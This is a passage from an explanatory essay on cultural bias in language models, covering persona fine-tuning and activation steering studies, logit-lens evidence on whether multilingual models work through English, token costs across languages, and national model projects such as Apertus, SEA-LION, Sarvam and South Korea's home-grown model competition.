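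They then corrected Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion weights, for the five personas it represented worst, all American. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The training examples came from 236 questions on subjects other than religion, with each persona's most common answer as the target. Training took under 14 minutes on one chip.

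The correction shrank the gap between Bielik's answers and those of the five American groups by an average of 16.8%. But the gap for Chinese personas grew by 50.2%, and results got worse for 20 of the 23. Results for Slovaks, whose answers about God resemble Americans', improved by 10.4% even though they weren't in the training data. The five worst-served personas were all American before the correction and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average over the 58 personas outside the training data showed no statistically significant change, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the harm to Chinese personas.

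Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the damage to a general push toward higher answers. They attribute Bielik's improvement to cultural patterns it learned from the other questions, but the same push could also explain the improvement. Only six of the 12 American personas outside the training data improved, which fits a general push better than a new understanding of Americans. The same procedure failed on Qwen3-4B. After training on five Chinese personas, the model matched four of them less closely than before and matched most American personas more closely.

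These results come from one question and three countries, with Slovakia used in place of Poland because the survey's latest wave doesn't include Poland. Training on the most common answer also discards minority opinions. Still, the study shows that a correction for one group can change the answers for everyone who uses the model.

### Adding a direction to the model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each layer, without changing its weights. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three small open models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values.

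They began with 600 everyday dilemmas that force a choice between the two ends of an axis. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. Half of the dilemmas served to find the steering directions. For each of these, they fed the model the situation with the answer from one end of the axis, then with the answer from the other end, and recorded the hidden state both times. The average difference is the steering vector:

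v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the hidden states for dilemma i with the two answers, and n is the number of dilemmas. When the model runs, the software replaces the hidden state h with h + αv at four chosen layers. α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model the other way. Increasing α beyond about 0.5 to 0.6 had no further effect.

Dang and colleagues tested the steered models on the other 300 dilemmas by measuring the probabilities they gave to the two options. Steering moved the models, but rarely along one axis alone. The researchers divided the unintended movement by the intended movement, so 0 would mean perfect control. The average ratios were between 0.72 and 0.81, so steering a model one unit toward secular values would typically also move it about three-quarters of a unit along the other axis. Using a written country profile along with the vector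 reduced the ratio for Llama from 0.72 to 0.53, but the other two models improved less.

Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and point out that the two axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474. Some of the coupling may therefore be accurate. But their ratio ignores the direction of the unintended movement, so it can't show that a model drifts the way real populations do. The correlation also leaves many exceptions. It would be hard to steer a model toward a very secular country that puts security first, for example, using two vectors that push it in nearly the same direction.

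The method can also reduce a culture to local settings in a single system. The dilemmas don't mention any country, so without the written profile, Denmark and Vietnam differ only in how strongly the engineers apply the same vectors.

Steering also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Under the strongest combination of vectors and prompts, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 73.4% to 70.4% for Qwen. The dilemmas are only partly validated. In a survey of 65 Vietnamese people, choices in the dilemmas tracked direct survey answers for six of the ten values. The models had only three to four billion weights, and the targets were country averages.

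### What users gain

The argument for steering is that untuned models lean American and Western, so leaving them untuned does not preserve Jordanian or Korean views. Prompting models by country brought the largest gains for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose people's views differ most from the models' default. Someone in Amman benefits from advice closer to local opinion, even if it overlooks the minority view there.

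Variation between users may also survive when variation within each culture shrinks. If every Korean receives the most common Korean answer and every American the most common American one, the two countries still differ. GPT-5.4's results on religiosity support this. The fine-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested are evidence against it, because the difference between countries collapsed in them. But those six models had to serve 14 countries at once, whereas a company can train a separate set of added weights for each group and switch between them. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier system, OpinionGPT, that did this for 11 perspectives. With separate versions, Bielik's worse answers for Chinese people would matter less, because Chinese users would have their own.

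Separate versions don't solve the problem within a country, because a version tuned to the typical Korean would give the woman with the job offer the majority's advice, whatever her own view of duty. A chatbot that learned from her conversations might serve her better than one tuned only to her nationality, but none of the four studies tests this.

Hui's position leaves room for the optimistic view. In his 2023 essay, he asks for technology that realizes its users' potential instead of competing with them or reducing them to patterns of consumption, and he wants people to integrate it with diverse human realities. A well-tuned chatbot could do some of this. To learn whether it does, researchers would have to study what people manage to do with it, because comparing survey answers can't show that.

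If a model reproduced every country's answers perfectly, including those of minorities, it would show that steering preserves differences in outputs and values. It would not settle whether steering preserves differences in the technology itself, because the learning method, hardware and owner would be the same, and the model would have succeeded by turning each difference into input. We would also need to know whether a group can make the system do something its makers would not otherwise have built, or make it stop.

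Survey scores leave out refusal. For example, the families in the cooperative want the chatbot to stay out of family decisions, and steering it toward Korean survey answers would never teach it to do that. A company could offer the same refusal as an option, but the families would then depend on the company to keep offering it.

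## Do multilingual models work through English inside?

The company behind the Korean chatbot started from a foreign model, which probably learned from far more English than Korean. The chatbot answers in Korean, but the calculation behind its answers might pass through something closer to English. People often say such models "think in English", a phrase that mixes several claims. The first is that the model uses English as a pivot, translating the Korean question into English, working on it in English and translating the result back. The second is that the model represents a meaning in much the same way whichever language expresses it. The third is that the representation includes the assumptions of English-speaking societies, so that the woman with the job offer would get American ideas about family in polite Korean. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

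### Reading a model's middle layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. It keeps a hidden state for each token, and every layer adds something to it:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ

Here hⱼ is the hidden state after layer j, and fⱼ is what layer j adds after taking the earlier tokens into account. The model turns the hidden state into a prediction only after the last layer. It multiplies the state by a table with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score called a logit. The formula given for reward scores, extended to the whole vocabulary, converts these logits into probabilities.

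The logit lens applies this last step early. The hidden state has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can take it from, say, layer 50 of 80, multiply it by the same table and read off what the model would predict if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist described the method in 2020. Researchers now use it to estimate a model's latent language, the language its internal representations are closest to between input and output. The lens shows only the part of the hidden state that resembles vocabulary tokens.

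### The experiment on Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Much stronger models have since replaced Llama 2, but later work still starts from this experiment. English made up 89.7% of the two trillion tokens in Llama 2's training data, and Chinese made up 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens.

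Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with an obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. In the translation task, a prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* (flower), for the model to translate (花). Other prompts had the model repeat a Chinese word or fill in the missing word in a Chinese sentence. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English equivalents, so they could track the probabilities of 花 and "flower" from layer to layer.

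In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed almost nothing up to layer 40. The entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, was about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits that would mean roughly equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens. Between layers 41 and 70, the prediction became sharp and the English word dominated. The Chinese word became dominant only in the last ten layers. The two smaller versions followed the same pattern.

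Wendler and colleagues cautioned against reading this as translation into English and back. They measured how closely the hidden state pointed toward vocabulary tokens, on a scale where 100% is the typical closeness of the tokens to one another. The figure was about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. So even while the lens showed "flower", most of the information in the state was unrelated to the immediate next word. They proposed that the middle layers work in a "concept space", where the concept of a flower lies near every word for it, and nearest to the English one because that word was the most common in the training data. In their interpretation, "the model's internal lingua franca is not English but concepts", though the concepts are biased toward English.

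### What happens with less English in training

If the lean toward English comes from the training data, changing the data should change the latent language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 166 words in four languages on three models of the same size, one trained mostly on English and two trained on a great deal of Japanese. Many words took several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the tokens' probabilities at each layer. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to ordinary Wikipedia sentences instead of word puzzles, and included a mostly Chinese model and a more balanced one.

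| Model | Training text | Latent language according to the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English, even for Japanese tasks |
| Swallow | Llama 2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | Mostly Japanese for Japanese tasks |
| Baichuan-2 | Mostly Chinese | Chinese, even for English sentences |
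| BLOOM | A fairly even mix of languages | None that is clear |

Baichuan-2 is the most telling case because its middle layers were closer to Chinese even when it processed English sentences, with English dominant only in the final layers. English therefore has no special role beyond its share of the training text. LLM-jp's middle layers leaned toward Japanese when the task was in Chinese and toward English when it was in French. A model with two main languages seems to use whichever is closer to the language it has to produce.

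The lean toward English also depends on the kind of word. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the middle layers. In a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the French nouns did, but the small grammatical words did not appear in English first. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages. Schut and colleagues point out that the variety of training languages can't fully explain the differences between models, since Mixtral and Llama 3.1 were both trained on plenty of French and German, yet Mixtral's words passed through English more often.

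Research from 2026 on Chinese-developed models is less clear-cut than the Baichuan-2 results. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) ran the lens on Alibaba's Qwen3 and on two models adapted for Japanese. Qwen3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than the Japanese ones. But Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so the lens often can't tell them apart, and the paper could only compare English with everything else. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) looked at written reasoning instead of inner layers. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did about as well on mathematics problems when reasoning in Chinese as in English, or better, and LLM-jp did best in Japanese. So a model can lean toward English in its inner layers and still do well when it writes out its reasoning in another language.

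The way developers add a language matters too. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared two versions of a Southeast Asian model during training, one trained only on pairs of translated texts and the other on ordinary multilingual text. On a Chinese task, the middle layers of both versions leaned toward English, but the version trained on ordinary text moved to Chinese earlier and more abruptly. Translated pairs are an efficient way to teach a language, but they may also tie it more closely to English.

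### Does the lens exaggerate the English?

All of these comparisons depend on the lens reading the middle layers correctly. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) examined the same hidden states with three methods. The first was the ordinary logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer so that its state resembles the final one. The third method did not use words. For each layer, it fitted a cloud of typical hidden states for each language, then identified which cloud a new state fell into.

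The logit lens consistently showed much more English than the other two instruments, which favoured the language of the task. In Llama 3.1, the logit lens still showed strong English at a depth where the clouds already pointed to the language of the question. The clouds sometimes pointed to an unrelated language, but in Apertus, an open multilingual model, that language was almost never English. The tuned lens is also biased, because its correction is fitted to the final output and can erase evidence of a detour through another language. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason.

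Bayazit and colleagues can't say which instrument is right, since nobody can observe a latent language directly. They also tested only models with seven to nine billion weights. But some findings hold despite the disagreement between instruments. On controlled translation tasks, English competed more strongly in Llama 2 than in Aya-23 or Apertus. Turning a base model into an assistant changed the estimates very little, which suggests that the Korean company's fine-tuning on conversations wouldn't change the latent language much.

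*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows that a lens's output can depend on the language of the texts used to fit it. It fitted one version of a lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then used both on Qwen. On 39 of 80 prompts, the English version decoded a hidden state into Latin script, while the Chinese version decoded the same state into Chinese.

Activation patching, in which researchers copy hidden states from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes, also provides evidence without relying on a lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used both a lens and patching, and found that English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script emerge first, around layer 16, while Russian and Chinese don't emerge until layer 24. In translation into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, common English words such as "the" rose from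 1% of the probability at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3%. Some English in the middle layers is to be expected, however, because these prompts translate from English.

The claim that multilingual models work through English is partly right. Models trained mostly on English do lean toward English in their middle layers, but training on more text in other languages weakens that lean or shifts it to another language. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that models translate questions into English sentences and reason in them.

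### Are concepts shared across languages?

The claim that languages share internal representations has better evidence, partly because several methods support it. Wu and colleagues compared hidden states for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning. The states within each pair were much more alike than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held even for BLOOM, which has no dominant language. The researchers call the shared region a semantic hub, after a theory in neuroscience that one area of the brain connects knowledge from sight, hearing and the other senses.

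The hub extends beyond human languages. When Llama 2 processed a list in a Python program, its middle-layer states after each comma were close to the English word "and". Python does not carry an English way of thinking, so a state's closeness to an English word is weak evidence about what that state represents.

Closeness alone doesn't show that the model uses the shared region. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues steered Llama 3's activations while it continued Spanish or Chinese texts, adding the difference between its hidden states for the English words "good" and "bad". The continuations became more positive, about as reliably as when the difference came from Spanish or Chinese words.

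Schut and colleagues ran similar tests and found that English vectors worked better than vectors from the output language. They conclude that the space is centred on English rather than universal. But the English vector may be a cleaner version of the same concept, because a model has seen the English word far more often.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether sharing needs a dominant language at all. They trained small models with about 178 million weights on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the English share from 90% to 20%. They then trained a substitute network that reproduces each model's calculations using features, units that tend to respond to one recognizable thing. Each feature received a score based on how evenly it responded across the languages:

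H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. Dividing by log 5 gives a score of 1 for a feature that responds equally in all five languages, 0 for one that responds only in Arabic, and 0.43 for one split evenly between two languages. In every mixture, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again toward the end. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that languages share features because of the architecture rather than the dominance of one language. Their models are tiny, though the pattern also appeared in a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights.

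The method comes from researchers at Anthropic, who applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Across the three languages, mostly the same features represented smallness and the operation of finding an opposite, while separate features tracked the language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They could also swap "small" for "hot", or one language for another, without changing the rest of the computation. The replacement features had to be several times stronger than normal, which suggests that the traced features are only part of the mechanism. English still had an advantage, because the shared features connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

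Other work supports the idea of a core shared across languages. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, identify a very small set of weights that the model depends on and that is not specific to any language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, find that the internal predictions of reasoning models develop in similar ways across languages, but describe the shared path as centred on English.

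Developers who want technodiversity can weaken a model's English pivot by training on less English, as LLM-jp shows, but shared concepts are harder to escape. If Harrasse and colleagues are right, a model trained without any English could still map every language into one space. It is less clear whether this is a loss, since the shared space lets a model answer in Korean about things it read only in English, and a bilingual person does something similar.

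### The unequal cost of tokens

English also has an advantage before the first layer. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary by giving the most frequent character sequences in a sample of text their own tokens. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get single tokens while words in other languages are split into pieces.

The word lists of Wendler and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how many tokens different languages need. They translated words that are a single token in English. In Llama 2's vocabulary, 55% of the French translations were also single tokens, along with 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The rest need at least two tokens each, so 100 such words take at least 145 tokens in French, 157 in German and 187 in Russian, compared with 100 in English. Companies generally charge for language models by the token, so at the same price per token, a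 Russian user would pay at least 87% more than an English user for these words. The model would also take longer to write them, and they would use up more of the limited number of tokens it can process at once.

These figures apply to a list of content words, mostly nouns, not to whole texts, and newer vocabularies are larger. Chinese can't be compared because the researchers selected only single-token Chinese words. Llama 2 splits many Japanese characters into bytes, normally three per character. Swallow, which started from Llama 2, has a vocabulary of 43,176 tokens, compared with Llama 2's 32,000, and LLM-jp has 96,867.

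Sampling languages equally doesn't completely solve the problem. Harrasse and colleagues built their vocabulary from equal amounts of all five languages, but it still split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model's first few layers had to reassemble before processing the words' meaning. Tokens may also affect the latent language. When Llama 2 only had to repeat a word, it still went through English for most languages. But for Chinese, with its single-token words, the Chinese word's probability rose at the same time as the English word's, or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that a lack of whole-word tokens pushes a language toward the English side of the concept space.

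### Do cultural assumptions travel too?

Zhong and colleagues tested the cultural claim most directly, by asking models in Japanese which month the new school term starts in Japan. The answer is April. In Llama 2's middle layers the lens showed "nine" or "September", when American schools start, and the correct answer appeared only in the later layers. "Nine" appeared once in Swallow, at layer 36 of 40, and never in LLM-jp.

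This example is striking, but it is weak evidence because it is one question from a small set, read with a method known to favour English. Llama 2 also gave the right answer, so a user would never have seen the American assumption. More importantly, the test can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of the texts written in it. If someone translated all of Llama 2's English training data into Japanese, a model trained on it would learn mostly about schools that start in September and might make the same mistake in Japanese. Swallow improved after training on 90 billion tokens of Japanese text, which contained facts about Japan as well as the language.

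Surveys don't settle the question either, because they measure only a model's answers. Those answers often lean toward Americans' answers, but this could come from the training text, the raters or the shared space. Sharing a space also doesn't mean that every concept becomes an English one. In the model trained on equal shares of five languages, Harrasse and colleagues found Arabic features that connected *qalb*, the word for heart, with its older sense of change or transformation. English has no such connection between "heart" and "change".

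Patching could test the claim more directly. Researchers could put the woman's question about the job abroad to the Korean chatbot in English and in Korean, copy the middle-layer state from the English run into the Korean one, and see whether the Korean advice becomes more favourable to leaving. If it did, the English representation would carry an assumption of its own. Otherwise, any American lean would have to come from somewhere else. The school question was easier to check because Japanese schools start in April, whereas Koreans disagree about what the woman owes her parents.

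## How are national and regional language models built?

A country or company that wants a model for its own language has three options. It can train a new model from scratch, starting from random weights. It can take an open model and continue its pretraining on local text. Or it can fine-tune an existing model on local instructions and norms, without further pretraining. Developers usually start from somebody else's model, as the company behind the Korean chatbot did.

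Training from scratch gives builders the most control. They choose the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the mix of languages and the training documents, and every weight comes from their own training run. Nearly all of them still use a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and train it to predict the next token.

Continued pretraining changes the weights and the mix of languages. It usually keeps the old tokenizer, because the model has learned separate weights for every token and would have to relearn them for a new vocabulary. Fine-tuning needs far less text. It adds relatively little knowledge and mostly affects how a model phrases its answers, which instructions it follows and which requests it refuses. Builders on the other two routes also fine-tune at the end, so all of them can set their own refusals, but those who start from a finished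 assistant first have to undo its existing ones. On all routes, builders mostly measure success with tests that laboratories use everywhere, sometimes alongside local ones.

### Apertus: training from scratch

Apertus is a Swiss model from two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training versions with 8 and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips at once. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not English. Most of the languages make up very little of the text, because the team kept those outside the top 20 in roughly the proportions found on the web. The team released the weights, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the data under permissive licences.

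The Swiss team wanted its models to comply with the data provisions of the European Union's AI Act, so it took an unusual approach to robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell automated programs to stay away. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect a page. The Swiss team applied the January 2025 versions to everything collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

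The team also changed the pretraining loss so that the model would be less likely to reproduce its training texts word for word:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. This formula, known as the goldfish loss, leaves out about 2% of tokens, selected by a calculation on the 50 tokens before each one. A passage that appears many times therefore has the same gaps each time, and the model never learns to fill them.

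Some other changes to the method were meant to make training more efficient. In a test with a smaller model, the team's new optimizer, activation function and other adjustments together reached the same loss as a standard design with 30–40% fewer tokens. A laboratory in any country could adopt these changes for the same benefit. The team adapted its tokenizer from one by the French company Mistral, which had the most even token counts across 55 languages of the four it compared. It built its training code on software from Nvidia.

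Apertus gets its values partly from the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles that draws on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. The team used the charter mainly to score answers to controversial questions, which made up about 73,000 of the 453,000 prompts in its preference training. It also added 226 examples based on the charter to the fine-tuning data and included a summary of the charter in the instructions it recommends for running Apertus as a chatbot. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the principles, and 97.3% of the answers that took a side were in favour. But the principles include preventing harm and giving accurate answers, which people in most countries would probably approve of. The survey shows that the charter is acceptable to Swiss people, but without a comparison group it gives little evidence of whether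 the charter is distinctively Swiss.

In preference training, the team used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from Alibaba, to interpret and apply the Swiss charter. The model sorted the prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones, matching human labels 73% of the time, and then rated possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter.

The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 67.2% on a test of knowledge about Switzerland in five languages, including Romansh. The best of the other fully open models scored 62.2%, but Meta's Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size, scored 74.3%. Apertus was also much weaker in mathematics and programming. Complying with data licences explains part of the gap, since a test version's average score on 13 tests fell by 5.8% when the team removed fine-tuning data with unsuitable licences.

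Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, also processes images and audio. According to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to an outside company, and the Basel news site Bajour runs it on its own machines to search records of cantonal debates. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports over four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version is in training, is due in 2027 and will focus on programming, mathematics and agents.

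### SEA-LION: continuing another developer's training

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asia built by AI Singapore, a national programme. It is a good example of the second route because its builders have switched base models several times. The third version, described in *SEA-LION* (2025), was built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma for 11 languages, including Indonesian, Vietnamese, Lao and Khmer. The builders said that most research centred on English and left the region under-represented. For the fourth version, according to *OpenSeal*, they continued training Gemma 3 on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages and Alibaba's Qwen 3 on about 100 billion tokens in seven.

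*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on the September 2026 release, describes another switch, to Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The team released two open models, with 30 and 120 billion weights. Training the smaller one on 150 billion further tokens, 1% of the text used to train Apertus, took 32 chips less than five days. The team trained the larger one on only 33.5 billion. The text included instructions in five regional languages, mathematics, code, and translations between English and each regional language. *OpenSeal*'s experiments suggest that translated pairs may tie a language more closely to English inside the model.

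The builders scored the resulting models with SEA-HELM, their own set of tests for seven languages. Native speakers helped write or translate the questions. The table compares the larger model with the Nvidia model it started from.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 |
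| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| All seven | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The gains were largest in the languages where the original model was weakest, which supports the builders' argument that general models neglect some languages. The smaller model improved less, from 46.89 to 51.57 overall. On questions about culture, the larger model improved in all seven languages, while the smaller one got slightly worse in Thai. Scores in Filipino improved even though the extra pretraining contained no Filipino text, so the gain must have come from the other languages or from the fine-tuning.

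Performance in Burmese and Tamil still lags behind, which the builders think is partly because of the tokenizer. They kept Nvidia's, which produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, so the model learns less from each training token. More Tamil data helps, but it can't fully make up for a vocabulary that splits Tamil into fragments.

The fine-tuning depended on Nvidia too. It used on-policy distillation, in which the SEA-LION model writes an answer, a stronger "teacher" model computes which token it would have favored at each position, and training moves the SEA-LION model towards those preferences. The teacher was the largest Nemotron 3, with 550 billion weights. The team then merged the resulting model's weights with those of Nvidia's own finished models. This probably preserved general ability, but it also brought in the teacher's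 habits, including which requests it refuses. Training meant to strengthen local ability can therefore weaken a local norm. In tests of whether the model recognizes unsafe or culturally inappropriate content, the larger SEA-LION model's score rose from 0 to 65.55 in Tamil but fell from 55.19 to 49.32 in Indonesian.

AI Singapore mainly keeps its data, tests and staff from one version of its model to the next. This is a reasonable use of public money, since each new base model brings improvements that Singapore didn't have to pay for. The drawback is that another company has already decided most of what the model is before work in Singapore begins.

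### Sarvam: from tuning a foreign model to pretraining

The Indian company Sarvam AI built its earlier model, Sarvam M, by tuning a foreign one, Mistral Small. Sarvam M had 23.6 billion weights. In February 2026, the company launched two larger models. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, it trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on chips supplied through the government's IndiaAI Mission. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) reports that the 30-billion-weight model was pretrained on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Apertus. Both models are mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token to save computation.

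When Sarvam moved from tuning an existing model to training its own, it could make decisions about tokenization and architecture that tuning had not allowed, and it collected its own data at every stage. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the older model 8 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of general ability, compared with 12 for the 30-billion-weight model and 18 for the 105-billion-weight model. Both newer models are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

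These scores don't show that training from scratch was the better route. The new models are more recent and larger, and the one closest in size to Sarvam M gained only four points. The index also doesn't test Indian languages, although the Indian government's Press Information Bureau gives language as a main reason for supporting the company with 246.72 crore (about 2.5 billion) rupees. Tuning Mistral Small further might have helped Indian users just as much for far less money, though it would have left Sarvam dependent on Mistral for its next base model.

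Sarvam's founder, Pratyush Kumar, says that everything is "from scratch, with no data dependency". Outsiders can't easily confirm this from the weights alone. The instructions for running Sarvam's 105-billion-weight model use small programs written for GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, to separate reasoning and tool requests from the rest of the output. This shows that Sarvam shares a format and some tools with a Chinese developer, but it isn't evidence that Sarvam reused the developer's weights.

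### South Korea's rule for a home-grown model

South Korea needed a more exact definition of "from scratch" because money depended on it. In June 2025, the government launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In August, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams from 15 candidates: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to drop one team after the first evaluation but dropped two in January 2026.

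NC AI was eliminated because its model performed poorly. Naver Cloud did well on performance and usability, but it had used a vision encoder, a network that turns images into numbers a language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen with its pretrained weights. Yoo's *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy* also mentions an audio encoder. The ministry ruled that a team using pretrained weights does not meet the independence requirement. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*, developers must reset the weights and retrain them themselves, to ensure domestic development and avoid risks from foreign licences. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called this "the minimum condition for independence".

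The rule is about weights, so a team can apparently still copy a published design if it trains the copy itself. The rule would disqualify the Korean chatbot, Sarvam M and every SEA-LION model described here. The newer Sarvam models would pass if the company's account is accurate. Apertus would also pass, even though a Qwen model judged how well its answers followed the Swiss charter, because the judge's weights never became part of Apertus. A foreign judge has much more influence on a model's values than a foreign vision encoder does. The ministry's rule is easy to state and fairly easy to enforce, but it does not cover this kind of dependence.

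Naver Cloud replied that it had built its own architecture and software for running the model, and that it could replace the encoder at any time. Engineers added that reusing open encoders is normal practice and saves time. These points are fair, but they mostly show that the dependence was shallow, and the ministry had asked for no dependence at all. Other critics suspected that an American component would have drawn less objection. The decision doesn't show whether they were right, because the disputed parts were all Chinese.

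The ministry announced an extra round to fill the empty place, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that neither of the eliminated teams wanted to return. Motif Technologies, a startup, joined for the second round but was eliminated in August, as Lee Gyu-lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) describes. Motif's model had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reports that the company demanded the detailed scores and the ministry defended how it had weighted them.

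By October, the government was planning a second, larger effort to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) gives the budget as 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion will buy 10,000 Nvidia chips and 800 billion will pay for training data. The original contest will continue with more emphasis on industrial uses. According to Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and start the new programme in March.

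### Chinese open models as a foundation

Other developers besides Naver Cloud have built on Qwen. One branch of SEA-LION's fourth version does so, and *OpenSeal* lists SeaLLM 3, another model for Southeast Asia, which continued the training of Qwen 2 in 12 languages. Developers choose Qwen partly because its weights are open and partly because of its language coverage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name Qwen3 as one of the few open models that don't concentrate on a small group of well-resourced languages.

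Urbanomic's afterword welcomes this kind of entanglement, but the Korean ministry sees it as a danger. Yoo describes fears that relying on Chinese components could weaken a country's autonomy in national security, strategic decisions and cultural representation. Those risks aren't equally likely. Once a country has its own copy of a model's weights, the developer can't switch it off, although it may stop publishing new versions or change their licence. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is a more immediate risk. Blick mentions, for example, that Anthropic blocked access to Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. The effect on cultural representation depends on how much of the original model's training survives adaptation. The Korean rule avoids this problem by not allowing the original weights at all.

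### The builders' reasons and the levels of difference

The builders have good reasons for this work even if none of them mentions cosmology. SEA-LION's results in Burmese and Tamil show that general models can serve millions of people badly. Public institutions have to comply with the law, and the Swiss team has shown that a large model can respect website owners' wishes with some loss of performance. Public control matters to a canton that must keep its documents confidential. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, also argues that access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed.

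The table classifies the four cases by the levels of difference introduced earlier. The Korean column describes the competition's requirements for its teams, because their models differ.

| Level | Apertus | SEA-LION v4.8 | Sarvam's 2026 models | South Korea's competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and values | Swiss charter, mainly for controversial questions, with a Chinese model as judge | Better answers in regional languages, with an American model as teacher | Aimed at Indian languages and public services | At least 95% of the leading models' performance |
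| Data and language | New data in 1,811 languages | Regional text added to Nvidia's model | The company's own data | New weights required |
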